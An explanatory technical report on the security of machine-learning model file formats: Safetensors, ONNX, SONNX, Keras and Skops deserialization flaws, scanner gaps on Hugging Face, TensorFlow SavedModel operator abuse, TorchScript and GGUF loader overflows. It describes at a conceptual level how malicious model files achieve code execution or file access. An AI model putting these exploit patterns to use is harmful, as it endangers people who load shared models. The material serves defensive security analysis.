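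Most of the switching was automatic. Hugging Face runs a tool that converts a repository's PyTorch file and sends the owner the result as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Accepted pull requests from this tool accounted for 95.7% of the 418 additions. Of the repositories that switched, 98.7% also kept their old PyTorch files.

The researchers also collected 43,596 of the tool's pull requests. Owners had accepted 13.9%, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the tool or may not want to use it. But anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many of the pull requests may have gone to owners who had abandoned the model or never saw them.

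Only 27 of the pull requests had at least two comments from human developers, and a common concern in those was whether the converted model still worked. People reported corrupted files, worse results and, in one case, a file that behaved like the original model instead of the refined version. The researchers say the format itself might damage weights.

The evidence cited for this is a set of complaints, which don't show whether the fault is in the format, the converter or the code that loads the result. The format stores each number's bytes unchanged, so a converter that picks the wrong file or mishandles tied weights is a more likely cause. Whatever the cause, a team needs to compare the model's outputs before and after conversion.

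The sample leaves out every model created after Safetensors appeared, so it provides little evidence about new ones. In 2023, Hugging Face planned to make Safetensors the default for saving models in its Transformers library, and by April 2026 it described Safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site. Changing the default affects new models without each owner having to decide. This may help explain why the later study by Qin and colleagues found pickle files in fewer than a tenth of recently created popular repositories.

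### The PyTorch Foundation and PyTorch itself

On 8 April 2026, Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, and outside contributors have a documented way to become maintainers. Hugging Face's two main developers still run the project day to day. The project now depends less on one company, but the file format did not change, so the move did not affect the security of existing files.

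Hugging Face also said it was working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch might use Safetensors as a format for saving its own models. So far, PyTorch has added only partial support. In 2025, it listed Safetensors support as an unstable feature of version 2.8, limited to the component that saves and loads checkpoints for training across many machines.

Support widened in July 2026 with version 2.13, when PyTorch (2026) announced that `torch.load`, its standard loading function, could open a Safetensors file without a separate library. The announcement labels the feature "API Unstable", meaning its behaviour may change, and does not mention saving. The headline features that PyTorch (2026) listed for version 2.14 in September include no further Safetensors support.

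The new feature is convenient, but it does not force anyone to use Safetensors. `torch.load` detects a file's format automatically and still opens pickle checkpoints. If an attacker replaces a Safetensors file with a pickle file, a program that calls `torch.load` may open the replacement, and the program's safety then depends on the `weights_only` option. The Safetensors library's own loader would reject the file, so it better protects a team that has decided to stop using pickle.

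### The missing model structure

According to Hugging Face's *Torch API*, the function that loads a Safetensors file returns a dictionary that matches names to tensors. For the 104-byte file, the dictionary contains the name `fc.weight` and six numbers. It doesn't specify whether a program should multiply an input by those numbers, add them or ignore them, so a working model also requires the model's code.

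The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) says that the move "minimizes security risks associated with model architectures and execution". The part about architectures is misleading, because a Safetensors file does not contain the model's architecture. The checks on the file do not affect the code that defines the model, and that code can do anything other Python code can.

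Many users get the model's code from an installed library such as Transformers, so they have to trust the library and the site they downloaded it from. A team that trained its own classifier can use the class it wrote. In both cases, Safetensors protects against someone who can replace the weights but not the code. It gives much less protection when a stranger supplies both, as happens when loading a model also downloads its own Python files.

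## Exporting the computation as a graph of fixed operations

ONNX stores a model's structure in the same file as its weights, which removes the need for separate model code. Each step of the calculation becomes a node in the computation graph and names an operator that the runtime already implements.

### From Python to a graph

PyTorch's exporter builds the graph by running the model's code on "fake" tensors. According to PyTorch, these have shapes but no data, and wrapper objects around them record every operation. If that fails, the exporter tries again with a method that first analyses the Python bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python translates a program into.

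The exporter then simplifies the recording. PyTorch describes the result as one flattened graph without Python, so a model built from nested parts becomes a single list of tensor operations. According to PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025), the exporter puts these operations into a standard form and translates them into ONNX operators. It attaches the weights as named tensors, which ONNX calls initializers, and writes the file.

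Exporting a model runs its own Python code, so exporting an untrusted model is as risky as running it directly, even though the finished file contains no Python.

A single layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what the file contains. The layer computes y = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the rows of W are [1, −2] and [3, 1], and b is [1, −4]. For the input x = [1, 2], the calculation goes as follows:

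- Wx = [1×1 − 2×2, 3×1 + 1×2] = [−3, 5]
- Wx + b = [−3 + 1, 5 − 4] = [−2, 1]
- y = ReLU([−2, 1]) = [0, 1]

In ONNX, this takes three nodes. The last column is not part of the file and shows what the runtime computes for this input:

| Operator | Inputs | Output | Value for x = [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul | `W`, `x` | `p` | [−3, 5] |
| Add | `p`, `b` | `q` | [−2, 1] |
| Relu | `q` | `y` | [0, 1] |

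The file also describes the tensors that enter and leave the graph:

| Name | Role | Type and shape | Numbers in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | Graph input | 32-bit float, [2] | None; the caller supplies them |
| `W` | Initializer | 32-bit float, [2, 2] | 1, −2, 3, 1 |
| `b` | Initializer | 32-bit float, [2] | 1, −4 |
| `y` | Graph output | 32-bit float, [2] | None; the runtime computes them |

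Shared names connect the nodes. Add comes after MatMul because it takes MatMul's output, `p`, as an input. ONNX's specification requires every output name to be unique and forbids cycles, so a runtime can run the nodes in the order listed.

In an example from an older version of PyTorch's *torch.onnx*, the last layer of the image classifier AlexNet becomes one Gemm operator, which multiplies and adds in a single step. Another exporter might choose different operators for the same layer.

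The six weights here take 24 bytes and fit easily in the ONNX file. The format limits each file to two gigabytes, so larger models need a separate file for their weights, and PyTorch's exporter now creates one by default. The ONNX file then holds the name of the weights file. If the loader doesn't check that name, an attacker could change it to make the loader read some other file.

### Branches that depend on the input

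A graph made by recording can leave out parts of the program. Consider a function that returns its input when the elements sum to more than zero, and otherwise flips every sign:

```
def f(x):
    if x.sum() > 0:
        return x
    return -x
```

PyTorch's older exporter used tracing, which runs the model once on a real example and records only the operations performed. Suppose a Python function returns its input unchanged if the sum is positive and negates it if the sum is negative. Tracing the function with [1, 2] records only the first branch, so the graph returns every input unchanged. Given [−3, 1], the function returns [3, −1], but the graph returns [−3, 1]. The exporter raises no error, and the graph passes every test in which the input has a positive sum.

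Tracing can lose other information in the same way. According to the older documentation, when a model turns a tensor into an ordinary Python number, the exporter freezes that number at its value in the example. The exporter also drops text outputs without a warning. Programmers could keep the branches by first compiling the model with TorchScript, PyTorch's older system for running models outside Python.

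The newer exporter, the default since PyTorch 2.9, stops with an error on this function instead of picking a branch. It uses a fake tensor, which has no data, so it has no sum to compare with zero. sdpython's *to_onnx and a model with a test* reproduces the error for a similar model, and the error message includes a suggestion to use `torch.cond`.

Dupré shows how to rewrite a model this way in *Export a model with control flow to ONNX*. The programmer passes `torch.cond` the test, a function for each outcome and the tensors those functions need. According to PyTorch's *cond.rst*, the recorded graph keeps the test and both functions. In ONNX they become an If operator that contains two smaller graphs, and the runtime runs one of them for each input, depending on the test. With both branches present, the exported model correctly returns [3, −1] for the input [−3, 1]. In version 2.6, PyTorch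 still labelled `torch.cond` a prototype with limited support.

An error is much better than a wrong graph, but the newer exporter still fixes some choices at export. It hard-codes any argument that is not a tensor. If a function has a `flip` setting and the programmer exports it with `flip=False`, the graph has no way to turn flipping on. The exporter also records the shapes of the example inputs, so a classifier exported with one picture may accept only one picture at a time unless the programmer marks the batch dimension as variable.

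The newer exporter can also fall back to the older one when it fails, but this option is off by default. A team that turned it on to get past the error in this example could end up with the one-branch graph.

### Versioned operator sets

The exporter and the runtime must define an operator such as "Relu" in the same way. ONNX therefore publishes its operators in numbered sets, and every model file lists the sets it uses. A runtime must support all the operators in those sets or reject the model.

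Once ONNX has declared an operator set stable, the behaviour of its operators cannot change. Adding an optional setting to an operator requires a new version, even if the default value would preserve the old behaviour.

In the rules' example, set 1 contains an operator A, and set 2 adds B. Set 3 revises A and adds C, and set 4 removes A and revises C. A model that declares set 2 gets the original A, even on a runtime that also supports set 4, but a model that declares set 4 cannot use A.

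The operator sets have changed often. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 18 sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates to operators. ONNX's *API Reference* lists set 28 for ONNX version 1.23.0.

Runtimes may not support the newest operator sets. NVIDIA's *ONNX Opset Guide* lists 25 as the highest set supported by TensorRT 11, the company's software for running models on its GPUs. A model exported with set 28 may not load in TensorRT 11, so PyTorch advises choosing a set that the intended runtime supports.

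ONNX also has a tool for converting a model from one operator set version to another. It is more reliable for upgrades, because developers who change an operator must provide code to convert older models to the new version, while code for the opposite direction is optional. If a runtime supports only older operator sets, it is safer to export the original model again with a lower set number.

### Why a graph cannot ordinarily run arbitrary code

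Pickle files and ONNX files both refer to functions by name. Pickle's GLOBAL instruction can name anything Python can import, including `exec`, whereas an ONNX node can name only an operator that the runtime implements. The standard operators calculate with tensors or rearrange them, and none of them starts a program or opens a network connection.

ONNX's specification describes a graph as free of side effects. Apart from operators that generate random numbers, the same input should produce the same output, and running the graph should change nothing else on the machine. An attacker who rewrote the three-node example could set y to any numbers, but no operator would let them open a command shell.

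This is the main reason to accept the scikit-learn guide's description of ONNX as the "Most secure option" for saving a model. The guide compares ONNX only with Skops and three methods based on pickle. It does not cover Safetensors, so the label can't be used to judge whether ONNX or Safetensors is safer.

The same guide recommends running ONNX models in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine, because a graph can represent arbitrary computations, though this is different from arbitrary code execution. ONNX has operators for loops and branches, so a malicious graph could keep a processor busy for hours or fill the memory. It could also be designed to give wrong answers.

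The protection also depends on the program that reads the graph. ONNX (2026) states in its security assurance case that its core library never runs shell commands, and that code review and automated analysis enforce this. The statement covers the library that reads and checks models, but not separate runtimes such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, which most servers would use to compute the answers.

The ONNX project provides a reference runtime implementation but does not yet consider it safe for production use on untrusted inputs. Loading a model does not check that it follows the specification. A program has to call the checker separately, and a model that passes may still contain invalid nodes.

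### Custom operators

The clearest exception to the security argument is a custom operator, one that ONNX does not define. *On-Meter Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a study of solar power forecasting on electricity meters, needed one because its graph neural network used operations with no ONNX equivalent. The "graph" in a graph neural network refers to the connected points whose data it processes, not to the computation graph.

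Adding a custom operator takes three steps. First, developers describe its inputs and outputs in the training software and specify how to translate it. Then they export the model, which contains a node with the new operator's name. Finally, they write the code that performs the operation and add it to the runtime.

That code usually comes as a compiled library, and it can do whatever the server's own program can do, including reading files and opening network connections. A malicious library could work correctly as an operator while stealing passwords.

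The ONNX file contains only the custom operator's name, not the library that implements it, so an attacker has to persuade someone to install the library, perhaps by listing it as a requirement on the model's download page. A team can avoid this attack by accepting only models whose operators come from ONNX's own sets or from libraries the team has built or reviewed.

Many unusual operations do not need outside code. In an example from PyTorch's older documentation, a programmer who has written their own version of ReLU can tell the exporter to translate it into Clip, a standard operator that limits numbers to a range, with the minimum set to zero. ONNX also lets a model file define a new operator as a small graph of existing ones. A runtime without its own implementation of the new operator can run that graph instead.

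### What export costs

Some models cannot be exported without extra work. When the older PyTorch exporter could not translate an operation, it stopped with an error, and the programmer had to change the model or add support for the operation. The same problem affects simpler kinds of model. According to scikit-learn, its converter does not support every model in the library and excludes most third-party models. Programmers can write their own converters, but the documentation is sparse.

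A team in this position might replace the operation with a similar one, but may then have to retrain the model. Building the operation from standard operators avoids retraining, but the result can run more slowly. A custom operator keeps the original calculation but gives up part of the security benefit.

The exporter needs an example input, which also affects tools that save models automatically. MLflow's *pickle free models* warns that people saving PyTorch models will have to supply this input when formats without pickle become the default.

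The exported model is also a poor starting point for further training, because an ordinary export leaves out the training state. Since version 1.7, the ONNX specification has included an optional training extension, which lets a file describe how to initialize and update the weights. Runtimes that only compute outputs can ignore this extension.

The extension seems to have received little attention. Its operator set was still at version 1 in ONNX 1.20, while the main set had gone from version 12 to 25 over the same releases. A team that may want to improve its model later should store the original checkpoint and the Python class away from the server.

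### Stricter definitions for safety-critical systems

Two runtimes can follow the ONNX specification and still give slightly different outputs. This rarely matters for a website that sorts pictures, but in an aircraft, the developers have to show that the installed model still meets the requirements the trained model met.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA identify several gaps in ONNX that make this harder. They found that the definitions of some operators lack critical details and that the format does not specify what happens when a result is too large for its number type. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so a runtime needs a rule for 127 + 1.

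The order of operations is another source of differences. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, and in 32-bit arithmetic the position of the brackets can change the answer:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the number type cannot represent −99,999,999, so the computer rounds it back to −100,000,000. A matrix multiplication contains many additions, and the operator name MatMul does not specify their order. Valot and colleagues argue that a complete description would also need to cover the hardware, because some processors combine a multiplication and an addition and round only once.

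The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is trying to close these gaps by writing a safety-related profile, a version of ONNX with more precise definitions for use where certification is required. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and Critical Software. Jenn says in *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference, that the group wants to avoid diverging from the ONNX standard.

The profile is still in development. Jenn's talk presented initial results, and Critical Software's *Dependable AI* announces that conferences have accepted two of the group's papers for 2026. One defines operators mathematically, then gives a detailed implementation and a proof that it matches the definitions. The other applies the same approach to whole graphs. Together they provide a verified reference implementation that developers can test faster software against.

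Engineers still have to work around the missing tools. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) calls the SONNX approach promising but says its practical value depends on qualified tools, which are approved for certified development. The estimator's developers used standard ONNX to pass on the model's description, then rebuilt the calculation in SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software, and copied the weights across with a Python script.

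The Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) is an alternative to ONNX from the Khronos Group, an industry consortium that publishes open technical standards. Like ONNX, it describes a trained network's structure, operations and weights independently of the training software. Valot and colleagues cite earlier aviation work that used it. NNEF changes much more slowly than ONNX. Khronos released version 1.0 in June 2018, lists 1.0.5, from February 2022, as the current version, and is developing version 2.0 in public.

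A slow-moving standard is easier to certify against. The disadvantage is that a specification from early 2022 may lack operations that newer models need.

### Compiling the model into a fixed program

The ONNX specification allows a code generator to translate the whole graph into a program, which the team compiles before deployment. After this ahead-of-time compilation, the device runs one fixed program, with no general runtime and no code for reading model files.

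Compiling the model into the program removes any attack that works by giving the device a malicious model file, but changing the model then requires building and installing a new program. The team still has to trust the code generator and the compiler, since a compromised one could put anything into the program.

Valot and colleagues tried this with two helicopter models, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. For the loads model, two open-source generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, produced C code from the ONNX file. Neither supported the LSTM operator, which the weight model uses to process a sequence of measurements, so the researchers had to rebuild that model by hand in SCADE. They also report that they always had to adjust an exported file to fit the operators a generator supported.

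To decide whether a compiled model was close enough to the trained one, the researchers calculated how much additional error each requirement allowed. The trained weight model had a maximum error of 0.55, and the limit was 1.0. If the compiled model's output always stays within ε of the trained model's, its maximum error is at most 0.55 + ε. An ε of up to about 0.45 therefore meets the requirement, though the researchers calculated 0.44.

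Other requirements were much tighter. The strictest was an R² (the share of the variation in the data that a model explains) of at least 0.83. The trained model scored 0.841, so ε could be no more than 0.008.

The compiled models met these limits easily. On an embedded processor, the weight model's output differed from the original by at most 0.0000007 across 4,288 test samples, less than one ten-thousandth of the limit. The loads model had the same maximum difference with both generators, and its limit was 0.015.

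Using less precise numbers had a much larger effect. In tests on an ordinary server with a modified ONNX runtime, the weight model differed by up to 0.003 with FP16, a common 16-bit number type, and passed. With BF16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps fewer digits, the difference reached 0.02 and the model failed.

These measurements cover only the test inputs. An untested input could produce a larger difference, and Valot and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that none can.

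## Data formats that can still call code

A `.keras` file describes a model's structure in JSON, the same notation that Safetensors uses for its header. The Safetensors header lists only tensors. The JSON in a `.keras` file also names Python classes, and Keras, a library for building models, looks up each name and calls what it finds. A simplified entry for a layer with ten outputs looks like this:

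`{"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 10}}`

To rebuild the layer, the loader imports the module `keras.layers`, fetches the class `Dense` and calls it with `units` set to 10. Although the JSON is only text, loading it involves the same steps as pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions. If the loader accepts any module and any name, an attacker can replace `Dense` with a harmful function, so the user's safety depends on how the loader checks names.

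Digregorio and colleagues looked for gaps in those checks in Keras and in Skops, the format for scikit-learn models. They chose these two because both could restore a complete model and were presented as secure. By reading the source code, they found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code.

### Keras's safe mode

A Lambda layer in Keras can wrap any Python expression, and saving one can put compiled Python code in the model file. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, treats this as an example of a common weakness in systems that package data with code. Since version 2.13, Keras has had a `safe_mode` setting, on by default, that blocks the loading of code stored this way.

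Even with stored code blocked, a Keras file could still refer to code already on the machine. In CVE-2025-1550, the loader looked up whatever module and name the file gave, and if it found an ordinary Python function, it made no further checks. An attacker could name a function that starts other programs, and Keras would treat it as a layer. The file could also supply the function's arguments, because Keras files describe what each layer receives as input.

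Keras's developers responded with an allowlist of modules, most of them Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then found an attack using only Keras functions. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of containing code, and safe mode allowed this. One internal function could switch safe mode off, and another could then load a second model without protection. Both functions had legitimate uses, so an allowlist of whole modules did not block them. A researcher at the security company JFrog independently reported a related attack that downloads files, so this vulnerability has two CVE entries.

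The remaining Keras flaw was much simpler. Keras still opens models in HDF5, its older format, which can also contain Lambda layers. When a user loaded an HDF5 file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras never passed the setting to the code that reads HDF5, so any code in the file ran without warning.

Google's security team, which handles vulnerability reports for Keras, marked this flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier where any bypass counts as a vulnerability. It also said that a truly safe mode "in Python for this isn't really possible". It added that the Keras team might disagree, and the Keras team did fix the flaw.

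Later flaws support Google's caution. *CVE-2025-49655*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one in Keras versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2. A model file could run code even in safe mode if it included a Keras class that wraps PyTorch models.

The CVE catalogue also misses some problems. In January 2025, Keras's developers stopped a rarely used weights format from loading pickle data, but they published no security advisory. According to Digregorio and colleagues, someone had reported the problem through a bug bounty platform almost a year earlier, but the platform appears to have rejected the report.

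Many users also keep old versions. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9 fixed the first flaw, it was the most downloaded version, but the second and third most downloaded dated from 2023 and together had about two million downloads. Automated systems probably made many of those downloads, so the total does not show how many people were exposed.

### Skops and its approval list

Before loading a file with Skops, the user can list the types in it that Skops does not already trust. Skops refuses to load the file unless the user approves those types.

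CVE-2025-54412 made the list of names that Skops shows users for approval misleading. Skops can call functions from Python's `operator` module, which mostly provides basic operations such as addition but can also call other functions. Skops read a module name and a function name from the file and showed them to the user together, but when loading, it ignored the module name and always took the function from `operator`. A user could approve what looked like part of scikit-learn while Skops called a function from `operator` instead.

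In CVE-2025-54413, the file named a part of an object to retrieve, such as one of its methods. Skops checked the object's declared type, but not whether the declaration was true or which part the file named. An attacker could start with a harmless scikit-learn model and move from part to part until reaching Python's built-in functions, including `exec`.

The last flaw was in a tool that writes model cards, which are documentation pages for models. The tool loaded the model first, and if the file was not a ZIP archive, it silently switched to joblib, a loader based on pickle. It chose the loader based on the file's contents, so code in a pickle file renamed to end in `.skops` would still run.

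| Vulnerability | Severity out of 10 | Validation error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 | No limit on which functions a file could name | Version 3.9 accepts names only from listed modules |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | 8.6 each | Trusted every function in an approved module | Keras accepts only its own savable objects and blocks some internal functions |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 | Ignored safe mode for HDF5 files | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to HDF5 |
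| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | 8.7 | Checked a different name from the one it used | Version 0.12.0 requires the module name to be `operator` |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | 8.7 | Checked the declared type but not the requested part | Version 0.12.0 checks the real type and asks the user to approve the part |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | 8.4 | Switched to pickle without asking | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

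The Skops fixes give users more accurate information, but users still have to judge it. Someone who wants to load a model may approve an unfamiliar function name without knowing what the function does.

### What Hugging Face's scanners reported

Digregorio and colleagues also tested whether Hugging Face's scanners would detect these attacks. Several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, they uploaded a working example of each attack with the company's permission. They added five Keras models for comparison: one with a malicious Lambda layer, two with harmless Lambda layers and two with none.

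Four scanners examined the files: PickleScan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and products from Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face shows the most severe result as the final label.

| Final label | Seven malicious files | Four harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 4 | 2 |
| "Safe" | 2 | 2 |
| No label | 1 | 0 |

The two malicious files labelled "Safe" were Skops models that exploited CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413. None of the scanners supported Skops, but Protect AI returned "No issue" and JFrog returned "not a model". Hugging Face labelled the files "Safe" based on these results. A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate.

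The malicious file without a label was a Keras model whose JFrog scan stayed queued, even after the researchers uploaded it again. The two harmless files labelled "Unsafe" were models with Lambda layers. Protect AI's rule flagged Lambda layers regardless of what they did, but its scanner missed the malicious Lambda layer in a `.keras` file, which JFrog detected.

PickleScan relied on file names, so it recognised a malicious pickle file ending in `.pkl` or `.pt` but reported "not a pickle" when the researchers renamed the same file to end in `.skops`, `.json` or `.keras`. Protect AI and JFrog still detected the renamed file used in the main test, but ClamAV reported no issue.

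Eleven files are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, and the scanners' developers may have improved them since. But the test shows that a "Safe" label may mean that no scanner could interpret the file.

### How safe mode affected users' confidence

The researchers then surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 who finished, 53 had loaded or shared models. These 53 rated how comfortable they would feel running four short scripts that loaded someone else's model.

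For the Keras scripts, respondents' average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to eight. Four of the eight specialised in cybersecurity, so only four of the 44 respondents from other fields still had this worry.

PyTorch's `weights_only` option raised average comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers suggest that the names of the settings may have influenced respondents. Respondents also knew that they would have to supply the model's code separately with `weights_only`, and some may have seen that as a risk. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

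Safe mode blocks code stored in Lambda layers, so some increase in confidence was reasonable. But people who stopped worrying about code execution altogether trusted safe mode more than Google's security team did.

The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contact, so they call the results indicative rather than representative. Respondents also saw both versions of each script, which differed only in the setting. This may have drawn their attention to the setting and made the measured difference larger than it would be in ordinary work.

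### SavedModel and operators with outside access

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a computation graph, as ONNX does. The danger is that TensorFlow has many more operators than ONNX, and some of them can access files or the network.

According to an older version of TensorFlow's security policy, a graph can read and write files, communicate over a network and start other programs, all with the permissions of the program running the model. Under the policy, a FileWriter operator that writes a file is working as intended, but a MatMul operator that let an attacker run code would be a vulnerability.

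The policy in TensorFlow's current repository states that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code" and advises running such models in a sandbox. TensorFlow generally does not count harm from an untrusted model as a vulnerability, so a lack of CVE entries about malicious SavedModels is weak evidence that the format is safe.

Replacing only the weights can still be dangerous if the graph can access files. In the older policy's example, a stored value decides whether the graph runs a harmless branch or an unsafe one, so someone who can change that value can trigger the unsafe branch without changing the graph. The current policy describes a model that builds a file path from stored text, which an attacker could change to redirect the model to another file.

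Zhu, Chen and colleagues (*My model is malware to you*, 2025) found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that remain in a saved model. They used language models to classify what these functions could do, then combined 20 of them into four attacks. The attacks leaked a file, exposed the victim's IP address, ran arbitrary code and opened a command shell. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the attacks.

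A scanner can easily look for operators with obvious names. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TF-301* describes a threat category for SavedModels that misuse standard operators such as WriteFile. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, by two researchers at the same company, instead looks for operators that can do more than their documented purpose suggests.

The researchers gave a language model the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 and tools for searching its documentation and the web. It found that an operator for loading datasets could read other files, one for printing messages could add text to a file, and one for debugging could send data to another computer. The language model's code examples did not always work, so the researchers recommend that a person check them.

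Two demonstration attacks used a toy model that multiplies its input by five. One sent the contents of a private file to an attacker while still returning the correct product. The other downloaded a malicious program and arranged for it to start later. Both attacks ran when the model computed an answer, so loading the file alone would not have triggered them.

To detect malicious models, the researchers propose running ordinary scanners first and then giving the graph to a language model. The language model first identifies each operator that could reach a file or the network. It then looks for suspicious sequences, such as finding a file, reading it and sending data elsewhere, and explains whether the scanned model seems malicious. The sequence matters because a legitimate text model may also read a file, for example to load its vocabulary.

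The paper gives no detection rates, so this remains a proposal. DITTO also uses a language model to judge suspicious calls, and its results varied considerably depending on which language model it used. The paper still recommends a sandbox for models from untrusted sources.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), a `.keras` file could also make Keras load an attacker's SavedModel even with safe mode on, and the attacker's code then ran during inference. NVD names only Keras 3.13.0, while the security company Aikido (2026) lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 as affected and 3.13.2 as fixed. Keras could correctly check every name in its own JSON and still be unsafe if a permitted layer opened a more powerful format.

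### TorchScript

TorchScript lets a PyTorch model run without Python, but its archives contain Python source files that describe the model's calculation, according to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301*. The archives also contain pickle files for the weights and other data. PyTorch runs the source with its own engine, which supports only part of the Python language.

CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader disclosed in April 2025, came from the TorchScript engine. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, explain that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files even with `weights_only` on. That setting restricted what a pickle file could import, but a TorchScript file could contain its own program. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a machine-written summary of their talk, reports that the engine had more than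 2,000 built-in operators. Zhou and Song found one that could write files and another that could read them.

PyTorch deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10. According to the release notes, TorchScript may not work with Python 3.14. PyTorch recommends capturing models with `torch.export`, which records a graph without Python code, and running them on small devices with ExecuTorch.

Deprecation does not remove TorchScript from existing programs or make old files safe. A team with a TorchScript model should export from the original Python class and weights if it still has them. If a stranger supplied the only copy, the team should treat that file as a program.

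### What a format can express

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's expressiveness, or the range of things a file can describe, matters more than whether the file looks like data. Three formats that use JSON support this view. A Keras file can refer to functions, but the entries in a Safetensors header cannot. Files from XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, do not need to name any code because all XGBoost models have the same basic structure, which the library already contains.

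ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel both store graphs in Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format. ONNX's standard operators only work with tensors, while some of TensorFlow's can open files or contact other computers.

The security of a format depends less on how complicated its calculations can be than on what those calculations can access outside the model. An ONNX graph can describe very complicated calculations, but its standard operators cannot read a password file. A custom operator can add such access, even if the rest of the graph is simple.

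The vulnerabilities also show that the loader matters as much as the format. Four of the six involved names that Keras or Skops translated into code. The other two arose because the software also accepted an older, more powerful format, HDF5 in one case and pickle in the other. Zhou and Song's attack on `weights_only` worked similarly. Restricting one format gives little protection if the same command also opens an unrestricted one.

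Digregorio and colleagues go too far in concluding that people must treat all shared models as code. They leave Safetensors to future research, and their evidence comes from formats that rebuild program objects, which Safetensors does not do. Safetensors users still have to trust the model's code, but they can get that code from a different source than the weights. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* recommends distributing weights and Python code separately.

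The loader for a narrow format can still contain mistakes. In the 2023 audit of Safetensors, Trail of Bits classified nine of its ten findings as problems with data validation, the same broad type of error as in Keras and Skops. None of the nine let an attacker run code, whereas all six flaws in Keras and Skops did. The two studies used different methods, so the counts can't fairly be used to compare how careful the developers were. The consequences are more informative, because a missed check in Safetensors let a file carry extra data, while one in Keras could let the file choose which function to call.

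## Bugs in the software that reads deployment files

Even if a file cannot name a function, its loader still uses numbers from the file, such as how many tensors to expect and where the weights begin. In a loader written in C or C++, failing to check one of these numbers can be enough to let an attacker run code. The loader reserves a block of memory, called a buffer, for data from the file. The program may store the addresses of functions it will call later near that buffer. If the loader copies in more data than the buffer can hold, the excess can overwrite one of those addresses, and the next call that uses it can then run code the attacker chose.

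A loader may also open a private file if it doesn't check the path that a model file gives for its weights. A program that writes to an unchecked path may alter a file that controls who can log in.

### The GGUF layout

GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, a C and C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes llama.cpp as the engine behind Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. A flaw in its loader can therefore affect people who have never installed llama.cpp themselves.

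According to the format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a file has five parts:

- The header has the letters "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
- The metadata holds named settings. One of them, `general.architecture`, tells the runtime which of its built-in model structures to use.
- The tensor table gives each tensor's name, dimensions (at most four), number type and position.
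- Padding, made of zero bytes, extends the file to the next multiple of 32, unless the metadata sets a different alignment.
- The weights come last.

The tensor from the Safetensors example, with two rows of three 32-bit numbers, would produce this file if the metadata had only one entry:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–23 | Header: "GGUF", version 3, one tensor, one metadata entry |
| 24–68 | Metadata: `general.architecture` is "llama" |
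| 69–117 | Tensor table: `fc.weight`, two dimensions, 32-bit floats, position 0 |
| 118–127 | Ten zero bytes of padding |
| 128–151 | The six weights |

GGUF has the opening signature and version number that Trail of Bits recommended for Safetensors, but its metadata is more complicated because it can include text of any length and nested lists. Even this tiny file has nine counts, lengths and positions that the loader has to check.

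### How a huge size can become zero

A 64-bit counter can hold whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Suppose a file declares a tensor with 2⁶² elements of four bytes each. The tensor needs:

2⁶² × 4 = 2⁶² × 2² = 2⁶⁴ bytes

An integer overflow occurs when a number is too large for the counter that holds it. If a file declares a tensor with 2⁶² elements, its size in bytes can wrap round to 0, as in the Safetensors flaw from the 2023 audit. The program then reserves too little memory, but a later step may still use the original count and write far past the end of the buffer. With a slightly larger count, the size wraps to a small positive number, and the request for memory looks ordinary.

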